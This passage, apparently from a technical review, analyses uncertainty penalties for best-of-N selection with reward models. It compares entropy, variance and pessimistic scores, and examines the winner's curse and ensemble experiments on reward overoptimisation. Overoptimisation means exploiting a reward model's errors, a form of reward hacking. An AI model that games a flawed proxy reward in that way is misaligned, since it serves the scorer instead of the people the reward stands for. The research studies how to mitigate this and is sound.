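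An entropy penalty can favour polarising responses. Suppose two responses both have a mean rating of 4.5. The first gets a 4 or a 5 with equal probability. The second gets a 5 with probability 0.875 and a 1 with probability 0.125. Their variances are 0.25 and 1.75, but their entropies are 0.69 and 0.38 nats. Any entropy penalty therefore selects the second response, despite its one-in-eight chance of the worst rating. No other distribution of whole-number ratings with a mean of 4.5 has lower entropy.

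Ebrahimi, Maasoumi and Soofi (1999), in *Ordering univariate distributions by entropy and variance*, conclude that no universal relation holds between ordering distributions by entropy and ordering them by variance. A penalty that works with one measure might therefore fail with the other, even with the same scorer.

Variance has its own weakness on rating scales, because it treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5. This is wrong if a response rated 2 is merely dull and one rated 1 is dangerous. The expected rating also treats these steps as equal, so a best-of-N rule that ranks by mean rating already relies on this assumption.

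Haas and Hüllermeier propose a measure that accounts for the order of the ratings. For each of the four cuts between neighbouring ratings, they take the probability q that the rating lies above the cut, then add up the values of q(1 − q). This gives 0.64 for A, 0.375 for B and 0.0475 for C, the same ranking as variance but with A and B much closer together. A version that adds up the entropy of each cut also places A above B.

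They compared these measures on 23 datasets with ordered classes, using ensembles of ten models built from decision trees. A good measure should let the user reject the predictions most likely to be wrong. When errors were weighted by their distance from the right class, variance and the two measures based on cuts did significantly better than plain entropy, with results pooled over total, aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. When all errors counted equally, the measures did not differ significantly. Entropy was better at detecting inputs from an unrelated dataset. These tests rank different inputs by the uncertainty of their predictions, and they use tabular data instead of text, so they are only indirect evidence about choosing among responses to one prompt. The results suggest that variance is the safer choice when the size of an error matters, and that entropy may help detect unfamiliar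 text.

### High means on a bounded scale

On a scale from 1 to 5, the variance for a given mean μ is at most (5 − μ)(μ − 1), which limits how much a variance penalty can lower a candidate's score. Response A reaches this limit because all of its probability is on 1 and 5. With λ = 0.1, a candidate with a mean of 4.8 loses at most 0.076, so it beats every candidate with a mean below 4.72, whatever their variances.

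Penalising entropy instead of variance doesn't help when a judge mistakenly gives a bad response a 5 with near certainty, because both are then close to zero.

### A yes/no verifier

Many verifiers for maths or code return only a probability p that a response is correct. If a correct response is worth 1 and an incorrect one 0, the expected reward is p and the variance is p(1 − p). The following calculations illustrate the formulas and are not experimental results.

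With a variance penalty, the score is

S = p − λp(1 − p)

The slope of the penalised score with respect to p is 1 − λ(1 − 2p). For λ up to 1, the slope is never negative, so the penalty doesn't change the ranking and the same response is chosen as under plain best-of-N. Above λ = 1, the score at first falls as p rises from zero, which reverses the order of some low-probability responses.

With an entropy penalty, the score is

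S = p − λH(p), where H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

and its slope is 1 − λ log((1 − p)/p). This is negative whenever p is below 1/(1 + e^(1/λ)), which is 0.27 for λ = 1. In that region, a response that the verifier considers less likely to be correct gets a higher score, because the verifier is more certain that it is wrong. At λ = 1, a response with p = 0.01 scores −0.046 and a response with p = 0.60 scores −0.073, so best-of-N returns the response that is 99% likely to be wrong.

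Penalising the standard deviation √(p(1 − p)) also causes reversals at every positive weight λ, although they are small when λ is small. Each entry in the table is the value of p below which a response loses to one that is almost certainly wrong according to the verifier.

| Penalty | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | no reversal | no reversal |
| Standard deviation | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Entropy | 0.31 | 0.65 |

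All three penalised scores are convex functions of p, so the highest score always belongs to the candidate with either the highest or the lowest p. With an entropy penalty and λ = 1, p above 0.65 gives a positive score, and the candidate with the highest p still wins if any candidate exceeds that threshold. The penalty can change the choice only when the verifier rates no candidate above 0.65, and then only to the candidate it rates least likely to be correct. A larger N makes this worse, because 100 candidates for a hard problem will probably include at least one with p close to zero.

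U adds no information to p because it is calculated from p, and other measures share this flaw. *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization* (2026) has a language model judge its own answers with one of two labels and defines the uncertainty as 4p(1 − p), which ranges from 0 to 1. To select prompts, the paper averages this figure over several answers, and it cautions that a high value doesn't prove the judge's labels are wrong. If a developer used the same figure to penalise responses, reversals would begin at λ = 0.25 instead of 1 because of the factor of 4.

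A yes/no scorer can avoid the problem by predicting its reliability separately. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, do this for a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution by the probability that continuing from there leads to the right answer. Their training data record how many of 16 sampled continuations succeeded. The model predicts a probability μ as usual, and a small extra layer predicts a concentration κ, which is high when the model has reason to trust μ. Together they define a Beta distribution, a standard distribution over probabilities, whose standard deviation is

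σ = √(μ(1 − μ)/(κ + 1))

Two steps with the same μ can now have different uncertainties. For example, a one-step solution with μ = 0.80 and κ = 4 has a standard deviation of 0.18, while one with μ = 0.75 and κ = 49 has a standard deviation of 0.06, so the second is chosen at penalty weights above 0.42. The uncertainty still depends on μ, but less strongly when κ is high. If every candidate had κ = 15 and λ were 1, a solution almost certain to fail would outscore only candidates with μ below 0.06, compared with 0.50 for the plain standard deviation.

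Li and colleagues score a multi-step solution by averaging μ − λσ over its steps, so one very uncertain step in a long solution has little effect. In a twenty-step solution, a step with σ = 0.4 adds only 0.02 to the average uncertainty, even though one wrong step can ruin the whole solution. In their comparison of scorers, they instead subtract λ times the share of steps whose σ exceeds a threshold, so differences in uncertainty below the threshold don't affect the choice.

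### Normally distributed rewards

When a scorer predicts a normal distribution for each reward, the entropy is

H = ½ log(2πeσ²)

with natural logarithms. Entropy, variance and standard deviation all increase with σ, so they always agree on which of two candidates is more uncertain. They differ in how much expected reward they give up to avoid the uncertainty. The table shows the extra penalty when σ doubles.

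| Penalty | σ rises from 0.1 to 0.2 | σ rises from 1 to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | 0.03λ | 3λ |
| Standard deviation | 0.1λ | 1λ |
| Entropy | 0.69λ | 0.69λ |

The entropies of two candidates differ by log(σA/σB), so the difference in their entropy penalties depends only on the ratio of their standard deviations. An increase from 0.1 to 0.2 is penalised as much as one from 1 to 2, even if a spread of 0.2 is too small to matter in practice. Entropy also falls without limit as σ approaches zero. A candidate with σ = 0.001 gains 4.6λ over one with σ = 0.1, so a response can win despite a much lower mean if the scorer is badly overconfident about it. Variance and standard deviation can't fall below zero, which limits this effect.

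The difference in variance between responses A and B, σA² − σB², equals (σA + σB)(σA − σB), so a variance penalty acts like a standard-deviation penalty whose weight is multiplied by σA + σB. It is harsher than the standard-deviation penalty when σA + σB is more than 1 and milder when it is less. Yang and colleagues describe the variance version as accentuating the penalty, but this is true only when the sum is more than 1. The two versions performed similarly in their best-of-N tests.

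The measures also respond differently to the reward's scale. If a developer multiplies all rewards by 10, differences in mean and standard deviation both grow tenfold, so the crossover weight for a standard-deviation penalty stays the same. Differences in variance grow a hundredfold, so the crossover weight for a variance penalty falls to a tenth. Differences in entropy don't change, so the crossover weight for an entropy penalty rises tenfold. Calculating entropy in bits instead of nats also lowers the weight at which C overtakes A from 0.83 to 0.57. Values of λ from different papers are therefore comparable only if the measure, its units and the scale of the rewards all match.

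Averaging several reward models also weakens the penalty. Yang and colleagues combine n reward models, each with its own normal distribution, by treating their errors as independent. If all the models have the same standard deviation, averaging divides it by √n and the variance by n. With five models, the same λ gives 45% of the single-model standard-deviation penalty but 20% of the single-model variance penalty.

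### Rejecting a response that can't be worse

A variance penalty can reject a candidate that is at least as good as the chosen one in every case. Johnstone and Lindley illustrate this with two lottery tickets, each with an even chance of winning. The first pays 25 if it wins and −5 if it loses, and the second pays 45 or −5. The second ticket is plainly better, but its variance is 625, compared with 225 for the first. The first has a mean of 10 and the second a mean of 20, so a variance penalty selects the first ticket at any weight above 0.025.

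The example comes from a 1969 argument by Karl Borch, a Norwegian insurance theorist, that ranking by mean and variance is logically absurd. Johnstone and Lindley consider this too strong. They think the example shows only that nobody can sensibly be indifferent between every prospect with one given mean and variance and every prospect with another.

The same thing can happen with responses. Suppose one response gets a 3 or a 4 with equal probability, and another gets a 3 or a 5. The second has the higher mean, 4.0 against 3.5, and its variance is larger only because its better outcome is a 5 instead of a 4. A variance penalty still selects the first at weights above 0.67. An entropy penalty correctly selects the second at any weight, because both responses have an entropy of 0.69 nats. But the reversals with a yes/no verifier are failures of the same kind, and entropy does worst on those.

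Dorka uses a score that avoids these failures. It is the expected value of −e^(−λr), where r is the reward. Low rewards reduce the score sharply and high rewards raise it only a little, but a higher reward never lowers it. With a yes/no verifier, this score ranks responses by p at every positive λ. For the three responses on the five-point scale, it selects A up to a weight of about 0.17, B up to about 0.22, and C after that. The variance penalty selects them in the same order. For normally distributed rewards, the score gives the same ranking as μ − (λ/2)σ². Dorka used it to train a language model, not to choose among finished candidates, but it could replace the penalised score in best-of-N because it needs only the predicted distribution.

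Economists have also tried to repair the mean–variance rule. *Strictly monotone mean-variance preferences with applications to portfolio selection* (2024) discusses an earlier repair, which never ranks a prospect below one that pays less or the same in every case. It can still rank the two equally, because it sometimes ignores any payoff above a ceiling. In best-of-N, such a rule would no longer prefer a plainly worse response, but it could score a good response and a better one equally and leave the choice to chance.

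## When does theory say that a penalty should help?

Most users of best-of-N just want the best answer, unlike an investor who may accept a lower expected return in exchange for less risk. For these users, a penalty is worthwhile only if ranking by the scorer's expected reward tends to pick the wrong candidate. Selection bias is the usual reason to suspect that it does.

### Selection bias

Suppose three responses all have a true reward of 0, and the scorer adds independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three scores averages 0.85, so selecting the response with that score appears to gain 0.85 but actually gains nothing. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that this happens whenever people take estimates at face value and choose the option with the highest one. In the paper's simulations, the average gap between the chosen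 option's estimate and its true value shrank as the options' true values moved further apart, and this still held after Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected an error in the simulations.

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) derives the size of the effect for systems that repeatedly keep the best-measured of several proposed changes. Applied to best-of-N with normally distributed rewards and errors, the winner's score overstates its true reward on average by

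(1 − h²) × σ × m

Here h² is the share of the variance in scores that comes from true reward, σ is the standard deviation of the scores, and m is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution. If true rewards and errors both have a variance of 1, h² is 0.5 and σ is 1.41. With N = 10, the winner's score averages 2.18 and its true reward averages 1.09. With N = 100, these averages rise to 3.55 and 1.77, so the true reward increases along with the overstatement.

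An overstated score does no harm by itself. *Valuing Winners* (2026), which studies the same bias in randomised experiments, points out that someone who wants the best outcome only needs to choose the best option, even if its estimated value is too high. When all the scores are equally noisy, the option with the highest score is still the best guess, so a penalty would not help.

The choice of candidate gets worse when some scores are noisier than others, because noisy candidates are over-represented among the winners. Suppose half of the candidates have an error variance of 1 and the other half 0.25, while true rewards follow a standard normal distribution in both halves. A noisy candidate is then 4.6 times as likely as a precise one to score above 3, so about 82% of the candidates above 3 are noisy.

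*Reward Selection with Noisy Observations* (2023) notes that choosing the option with the highest observed reward can be arbitrarily bad, even with only two options. For example, one response might have a true reward of R and almost no noise, while the other has a true reward of 0 and noise far larger than R. The worse response gets the higher score about half the time, so the average loss is about R/2, and R can be arbitrarily large.

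### Shrinkage

Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian correction, which combines each estimate with what was known beforehand. Suppose that true rewards have a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1 before scoring, and that a score s has error variance v. The expected true reward given the score is

s / (1 + v)

This pulls each score towards the average of 0, and pulls noisier scores further. The table compares it with a variance penalty of weight 1.

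| Score | Error variance | After shrinkage | After subtracting the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1.5 | 0.25 | 1.2 | 1.25 |
| −1.5 | 0.25 | −1.2 | −1.75 |
| −2.0 | 1 | −1.0 | −3.0 |

For the two high scores, both methods rank the more certain candidate higher, although its score is lower. For the two low scores, shrinkage ranks the noisier candidate higher, because a very unreliable low score is weak evidence that the response is bad, whereas subtraction ranks the more certain candidate higher at every positive weight.

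Whether this matters depends on which average is meant. If it is the average for the current prompt, the best of many candidates will almost always score above it, so subtracting a penalty moves its score in the right direction. If it is the average over all prompts, every response to a hard prompt may score below it, and a penalty then favours the wrong candidates.

Even for high scores, a constant weight only approximates shrinkage. The shrinkage formula subtracts sv/(1 + v), which is a variance penalty with a weight of s/(1 + v). The correct weight therefore rises with the score, because higher scores tend to overestimate quality by more.

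### What if the expected reward is already right?

Shrinkage already corrects fully for noise, so subtracting a further penalty from 1.0 and 1.2 could only make the choice worse on average. This is the main theoretical objection to uncertainty penalties.

More generally, suppose μ is a correct posterior mean, meaning the average true reward given everything the scorer has observed. Selection then causes no bias, because the choice depends only on information that μ already takes into account. If best-of-N selects a candidate with μ = 1.2, its true reward averages 1.2. Selecting a candidate with a lower μ reduces expected true reward, however uncertain the reward of the highest-μ candidate is. A risk-neutral chooser, who cares only about average reward, should therefore rank by μ without a penalty.

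The objection applies to some of the methods that supply U. In the last-layer Laplace approximation, the small constant added to the curvature matrix corresponds to a prior belief that the weights are close to zero. If the developer trains the weights with the same prior, the predicted reward is already approximately a posterior mean. Under the model's assumptions, a risk-neutral chooser then has no reason to subtract the standard deviation.

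But those assumptions fail if the prior is wrong, the features don't distinguish good responses from bad ones, or the relation between features and reward isn't linear. The scorer is then misspecified, and its μ isn't a correct posterior mean.

*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) gives a noise-free example. The outcome depends on a setting between 0 and 1, peaks at an intermediate point t₀ and is zero at 1. The fitted model is accurate and calibrated on randomly chosen settings, but it recommends a setting of 1, where it predicts (1 + t₀)/2 times the best possible outcome. If t₀ = 0.9, it predicts 95% of the best possible outcome when the actual outcome is zero. A reward model that scores longer answers higher could fail in the same way.

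The objection doesn't apply under misspecification, but a penalty isn't guaranteed to work. For a risk-neutral chooser, U must still meet the within-prompt condition and be higher for the candidates that the scorer overrates.

### Aversion to bad outcomes

A chooser may also have good reason not to be risk-neutral. One dangerous answer about medication can do more harm than several excellent answers do good, and disagreement among raters can be a reason for similar caution. Economists represent such preferences with a utility function, which assigns a value to each outcome. A common choice is exponential utility, whose expected value is the score that Dorka used:

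u(r) = −e^(−ar)

The constant a > 0 sets the strength of the aversion. If the reward is normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ², the expected utility is

E[u(r)] = −e^(−aμ + a²σ²/2)

A guaranteed reward of c has utility −e^(−ac). Setting the two equal gives the guaranteed reward that the chooser would accept in place of the uncertain one:

c = μ − (a/2)σ²

This is the penalised score with variance as U and λ = a/2. With a = 1, a response with μ = 2.0 and σ = 1 is worth 1.5, while one with μ = 1.8 and σ = 0.5 is worth 1.675. The chooser prefers the second even if both predictions are correct.

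The derivation supports subtracting the variance, not the standard deviation or the entropy. This should be the total variance, because a bad outcome is equally bad whether it comes from limited data or from variation in the reward itself. The derivation applies only if the developer is averse to risk in individual responses. A developer who cares only about average reward over a million prompts has little reason to use the penalty, since independent errors largely cancel at that scale.

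**A chooser who distrusts the predictions.** Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, reach the same formula from a different starting point. They imagine an adversary who can replace the scorer's predicted distribution p with a worse one, Q. The adversary pays for the change in proportion to the KL divergence between Q and p, and wants the lowest total of expected reward plus payment. The optimal Q multiplies the probability of each reward r by e^(−ar) and rescales the results to add up to 1. The resulting total is

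−(1/a) log E[e^(−ar)]

where the expectation uses p. For a normal distribution, this equals μ − (a/2)σ². A developer who is indifferent to risk but doubts the predicted distribution can therefore use the same score as one who trusts the distribution and dislikes bad outcomes.

The formula connects three common ways of combining an ensemble's scores. As a approaches 0, it becomes the mean, which ignores uncertainty. As a grows without limit, it becomes the lowest score in the ensemble, which guards against the possibility that the most pessimistic member is right. For values of a in between, it equals the mean minus a multiple of the variance if the distribution is normal, and approximately equals it otherwise.

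The approximation can fail badly when only a minority of reward models detects a problem. Suppose eight of ten models score a response 4 and the other two score it 0. The mean is 3.2 and the variance is 2.56.

| a | Variance weight (a/2) | Exact formula | Mean minus weighted variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 2.90 | 2.94 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.54 | 1.92 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.40 | −1.92 |

At a = 1, the variance penalty is too lenient. At a = 4, it gives the response a lower score than any model in the ensemble gave it, which Hahami and colleagues note no distribution over the ensemble's scores could justify. They still recommend the variance formula as a default, because small ensembles don't give a reliable estimate of the distribution's shape. Even the variance estimate has a relative error of about 71% for an ensemble of five.

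Hahami and colleagues also derive a version that rewards uncertainty. If e^(ar) represents the probability that a response with reward r is optimal, averaging over normally distributed rewards gives the score μ + (a/2)σ². Bayesian reasoning alone therefore doesn't imply a penalty. The penalty comes from assuming that an adversary will exploit the scorer's errors.

The paper contains no experiments, and it concerns training, where the objective already includes a coefficient β that limits how far the language model can drift. Hahami and colleagues set a = 1/β for simplicity, which gives a variance weight of 1/(2β) with nothing left to tune, but they acknowledge that a and 1/β could differ. Best-of-N has no such coefficient, so their default doesn't carry over.

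### The guarantee behind pessimism

Pessimism needs no utility function and no predicted distribution, only limits on the scorer's errors. Suppose the true reward of each candidate i lies within bᵢ of its expected reward μᵢ. The lower bound Lᵢ = μᵢ − bᵢ is then never above the true reward, and pessimistic selection picks the candidate with the highest Lᵢ. Comparing the chosen candidate with the truly best one gives

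r*(chosen) ≥ L(chosen) ≥ L(best) ≥ r*(best) − 2b(best)

The first step holds because L is a valid lower bound, and the second because the selected candidate has the highest L. The last holds because the best candidate's true reward can't exceed its μ by more than b. The loss is therefore at most 2b(best), no matter how uncertain the other candidates are.

By the same reasoning, plain best-of-N loses at most b(best) + b(chosen). Suppose the best response is ordinary, with b = 0.3, and another candidate is a strange text with b = 3. Pessimistic selection loses at most 0.6, while plain best-of-N could lose up to 3.3 by choosing the strange text. Yu and colleagues analyse this advantage for best-of-N in a simplified setting with linear rewards.

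The guarantee requires the bounds to hold for all N candidates at once, so a larger N needs wider bounds. A single overrated candidate whose b is too small can break the guarantee. The guarantee also gives little protection when the best candidate is unusual. If the strange text were a brilliant proof with b = 3, pessimistic selection could lose up to 6 by rejecting it.

Pessimistic selection can limit the worst case while lowering the average. If μ is a correct posterior mean, it has a lower expected true reward than plain best-of-N whenever the two methods select different responses. The case for pessimism is strongest when the developer has reliable bounds on the errors but no trustworthy estimate of their average.

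### Pessimism without a score for each response's uncertainty

Many scorers provide no useful bᵢ, but a developer may know the average size of their errors. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) examines what is achievable using only that information. It measures the scorer's error by ε², the mean squared difference between the reward model's score and the true reward over the language model's ordinary responses to a prompt.

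Errors on rare responses can be large even when ε is small. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and one response in 400 has a true reward of 0 but gets a score of 1. If every other score is exact, ε² is 1/400 and ε is only 0.05. The chance that at least one of these overrated responses appears among the candidates is 63% with N = 400 and 92% with N = 1,000. Best-of-N chooses such a response over any candidate with a score below 1.

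The loss also depends on how often the language model produces good responses, which Huang and colleagues call coverage. Let π* be an ideal way of selecting responses and π the language model's own distribution. The coverage coefficient is

C = average of π*(y)/π(y) over responses y drawn from π*

If 5% of the model's responses are correct and π* picks among those in proportion to π, each correct response is 20 times as likely under π* as under π, so C = 20. A smaller C means better coverage.

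For rewards between 0 and 1, Huang and colleagues prove that the expected loss of best-of-N relative to π* is at most, up to constant factors,

C log(1/ε)/N + √N × ε

once N is large enough relative to C. The first part shrinks with N because good responses are more likely to appear among the candidates. The second grows with N because overrated ones are too. Huang and colleagues also construct cases in which the loss does grow like √N × ε, so the decline isn't just an artefact of a loose bound.

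Even with the best N, the guaranteed bound for best-of-N shrinks only in proportion to ε^(2/3), where ε is the scorer's error, ignoring logarithmic factors. Cutting the error by a factor of 1,000 therefore cuts this bound by a factor of only 100. The best bound possible from scores and response probabilities is proportional to √C × ε, so it would fall by a factor of 1,000.

Best-of-N nearly achieves this better rate when the largest ratio π*(y)/π(y) is close to the average ratio. In the example with correct and incorrect answers, both are 20. They can differ greatly when a few responses are much better than the other good ones.

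Huang and colleagues propose an algorithm called InferenceTimePessimism, in which a setting β, separate from N, controls how strongly selection favours high scores. A larger β makes selection more cautious.

1. The language model samples N responses, and the reward model scores them.
2. The algorithm finds a threshold t at which the average of max(0, (score − t)/β) over the responses equals 1.
3. Each response gets the weight max(0, (score − t)/β), which is zero at or below the threshold and rises in a straight line above it.
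4. The algorithm goes through the responses and accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight. It returns the first one accepted, or an extra sample if it accepts none.

Suppose four responses score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. With β = 0.2, the threshold is 0.33, and the weights give selection probabilities of 0%, 8%, 33% and 58%. With β = 0.05, only the highest-scoring response has a positive weight.

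The weights maximise expected score minus β times the χ² divergence, which measures how far selection moves from the language model's own distribution. Penalising this divergence limits the effect of the scorer's errors, because the average error on selected responses can't exceed √C′ × ε, where C′ is the coverage coefficient of the selection distribution and rises with the divergence. An overrated response may still be selected, but only with limited probability. With the right β, the loss reaches the best possible rate, √C × ε, and the guarantee doesn't get worse as N grows.

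This is pessimism about the selection as a whole, and like soft best-of-N, it does not use the scorer's uncertainty about a particular response. The limit on what any method can achieve is for methods that use only scores and response probabilities. A U that identifies overrated responses would add information, so a penalised score could in principle do better than that limit.

Huang and colleagues tested the algorithm on school maths (GSM8K), competition maths (MATH), and the maths and chemistry questions of MMLU, a multiple-choice test. The table shows the percentage improvement in accuracy over the ordinary responses of Phi-3-Mini, a small language model. Each cell gives the result for the pessimistic algorithm first, then for best-of-N with N = 8,192.

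| Reward model | GSM8K | MMLU | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 0.9 / −5.6 | −0.7 / −5.6 | 3.4 / 3.3 |
| Gemma | 5.6 / 4.1 | 14.3 / 7.6 | 18.4 / 15.4 |
| Llama | 12.0 / 12.1 | 24.5 / 25.4 | 41.5 / 41.7 |
| ARMO | 12.4 / 13.1 | 21.1 / 16.2 | 26.7 / 21.7 |

The pessimistic algorithm has the higher average in eight of the twelve comparisons, but the reported error ranges are clearly separate only for GSM8K with OASST, the smallest reward model. The comparison also favours the algorithm, because the researchers chose the best β for each case but kept N fixed for best-of-N. Huang and colleagues suspect that the differences are small because answers are either right or wrong, and their theory predicts that a well-tuned best-of-N is nearly optimal in that case. The algorithm's clearest advantage is that accuracy stays nearly steady or improves as N grows, so choosing too large an N does little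 damage.

### Should caution depend on the prompt?

A fixed level of caution may be too high for some prompts and too low for others. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, argue that it should depend on how the candidates' scores are distributed near the maximum. They rescale scores to lie between 0 and 1 and describe the upper end of the distribution with a number κ:

P(score is within u of the maximum) ≈ u^(1/κ)

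About 32% of responses score above 0.9 when κ = 2, but only one in 10,000 does when κ = 0.25. Hsu and colleagues say the tail is heavy when κ is large and light when κ is small. A heavy tail here means that many responses score close to the maximum, whereas the term usually refers to rare but extreme values.

They compare soft best-of-N, whose weights rise exponentially with the score, with the method of Huang and colleagues, whose weights rise linearly. They conclude that linear weights are needed when the scores have heavy tails, because exponential weights amplify the scorer's errors too much. When the tails are light, high scores are so rare that exponential weights are needed to find them.

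The argument for heavy tails relies on an inaccurate approximation. Their bound multiplies the scorer's error by a distortion factor, √(average of w²) / (average of w), where w is the weight of a response. For exponential weights e^(score/τ), they estimate this factor as 1 + 1/(4τ²κ), which grows rapidly as τ falls. The estimate keeps only the first terms of a series whose later terms are just as important when τ is small. With κ = 10 and τ = 0.1, the estimate is 3.5, but the exact factor for their distribution is 1.1. With κ = 0.1 and the same τ, the exact factor is 3.0. In this example, exponential weights amplify errors more when high scores are rare, the opposite of what the analysis concludes.

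Best-of-Tails estimates κ separately for each prompt with the Hill estimator, a standard tool for studying extreme values. It takes the K highest scores, with K about √N, and measures how far each is from the maximum possible score. It then divides the (K+1)th score's distance by each of these distances and averages the natural logarithms of the ratios. For example, suppose K = 4, the maximum is 1, and the top five scores are 0.95, 0.90, 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80. The fifth score's distance from 1 is 0.20, and the top four distances are 0.05, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.15. The ratios are 4, 2, 2 and about 1.33, which gives an estimate of 0.77.

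The method then sets

α = 1 + κ/(κ + κ₀)

and gives each response the weight [1 + (α − 1) × score/τ]^(1/(α − 1)). The weights are nearly exponential when α is close to 1 and form a straight line at α = 2. With κ = 0.77 and κ₀ = 0.1, α is 1.88, close to the cautious end. Finally, the method draws one candidate at random in proportion to the weights. In most of the experiments, κ₀ was the median estimate of κ over the prompts, so about half of the prompts had an α above 1.5.

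Hsu and colleagues tested Best-of-Tails with three language models and four reward models on the same three benchmarks as Huang and colleagues, with N up to 1,024. They also tested it on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, using another reward model in place of human judgement. Plain and soft best-of-N typically improved at first and then declined as N grew. Huang and colleagues' method avoided the decline but stopped improving early. Best-of-Tails also avoided the decline, and it reached higher peaks of true reward than Huang's method. The main comparisons are shown as curves without a table of differences, so the size and reliability of the gains are hard to judge.

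These results support adjusting caution to the prompt, but they don't confirm the theory about tails, since a setting between two extremes could do well for other reasons. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that their formula for α is a heuristic and that the estimate of κ can be very noisy when N is below 50. The estimate can also be misleading when scores form several separate clusters. Because it uses only the spread of scores across candidates, it can't distinguish a response that the scorer confidently overrates from one scored accurately.

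## Does penalising disagreement among reward models help?

A developer with several reward models can rank candidates by their average score, which dilutes any single model's mistakes, and can also subtract a penalty for disagreement among the models. Because averaging alone can improve the ranking, a penalised ensemble can beat a single reward model even if the penalty contributes nothing. To isolate the penalty's effect, an experiment has to compare the penalised ensemble with the plain average of the same models.

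Suppose five reward models score response A at 9, 3, 3, 3 and 2, and response B at 4, 4, 4, 3 and 3. A leads by 5 points on the first model's score, but only by 4.0 to 3.6 on the average. The variances are 6.4 and 0.24, so a variance penalty selects B at any weight above 0.065.

This is an improvement if the 9 is a mistake. But variance is just as high when one model underrates a good response. If A's scores were 5, 5, 5, 5 and 0, its average would still be 4.0, with a variance of 4. If the 0 is the mistake, it has already lowered A's average by a full point, and the penalty lowers A's score again for the same error.

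### Ensembles with different fine-tuning seeds

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues tested averaging and penalties with the gold-and-proxy design of Gao and colleagues. The language model that wrote the responses had 1.4 billion parameters, and the gold model had 7 billion. The proxies had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion. The gold model labelled pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts. In one condition, the researchers reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among human annotators.

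Each ensemble contained five proxies, which the researchers fine-tuned from the same pre-trained model on the same data. The proxies differed only in the random starting values of the final layer and the order of the training examples. Coste and colleagues compared three ways of combining their scores:

- the mean;
- the minimum, which takes the lowest of the five scores;
- the mean minus λ times the variance.

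Taking the minimum also penalises disagreement. If the five scores come from a normal distribution, the lowest is on average 1.16 standard deviations below the mean, so the rule acts roughly like a standard-deviation penalty with a fixed weight.

The language model wrote 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. Generating and scoring them took about 700 GPU-hours. To obtain results for smaller N from the same responses, the researchers averaged over all possible subsets. If a rule sorts M responses from lowest to highest, the i-th response wins a random subset of size N with probability

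C(i − 1, N − 1) / C(M, N)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With M = 4 and N = 2, the four responses win with probabilities of 0, 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. When N equals M, only the top response counts, so the results at N = 12,500 depend on a single response per prompt.

With the 44-million-parameter proxies and correct labels, ensembles reached a gold reward up to about 30% higher than the average single proxy's. With 25% of the labels reversed, the gain was about 70 to 75%. These percentages are hard to interpret because a Bradley–Terry score has no natural zero.

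With noisy labels, selecting responses by their mean score eventually lowered the gold reward as N grew. Selecting by the minimum score, or by the mean with a variance penalty, showed no such decline. With correct labels, none of the three rules overoptimised, so the penalty had little to fix. Coste and colleagues found overoptimisation hard to observe without added noise, even at N = 12,500.

A disagreement penalty may also work better when label errors are random. Proxies with different seeds can fit the noise differently, and disagreement within the ensemble was much higher when the labels were noisy. Human errors are often more consistent, and disagreement won't reveal a mistake that all five proxies have learned.

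### How much does the variance term add?

The conference version, *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2024), reports the percentage of prompts on which each ensemble's choice had a higher gold score than a single proxy's choice at N = 12,500. The percentages are averaged over the five single proxies.

| Proxy size | Reversed labels | Mean | Minimum | Variance penalty (λ = 0.5) |
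|---|---|---|---|---|
| 44 million | none | 54.9 | 57.1 | 57.2 |
| 44 million | 25% | 57.8 | 58.3 | 58.2 |
| 7 million | 25% | 57.7 | 58.8 | 61.3 |
| 1.3 billion | 25% | 72.3 | 71.2 | 73.8 |

Averaging alone raises the win rate to 4.9 to 22.3 points above 50%. The variance term adds another 0.4 to 3.6 points. Averaging therefore accounts for at least two thirds of the gain in every row, and about 95% in two rows.

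The smaller differences may be noise. With 1,000 prompts, a win rate near 58% has a standard error of about 1.6 points. Differences between rules are somewhat more precise because the rules were applied to the same responses. The paper's reported standard deviations of 0.6 to 1.4 points describe variation among the five single proxies used as opponents, not how much the result would change with a newly trained ensemble.

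In the second row, the mean and the variance penalty have almost the same win rate, although only the mean overoptimised. This is probably because a win rate counts narrow and severe losses equally, whereas average gold reward also depends on how bad the losses are. The penalty may be avoiding a few very poor responses without improving the typical choice. For a developer mainly concerned about rare bad answers, the penalty could be more useful than the win rates suggest.

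Coste and colleagues report results for λ = 0.5 because it performed best in their tests. This slightly favours the penalty over the mean, which has no weight to tune. They also found that most reasonable weights worked well and suggest that tuning may be unnecessary. However, a weight of zero gives the plain mean, so a penalty that rarely changed which response was selected would also seem to work well at most weights.

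Ensembles of four did noticeably better than ensembles of three, and a fifth member added little. Ensembles help partly because they reduce the risk of relying on one bad training run. Among the single 44-million-parameter proxies, the one with the highest validation loss did not lead to overoptimisation, while others with lower losses did. Choosing a single proxy by its validation loss could therefore mean picking a worse one for best-of-N.

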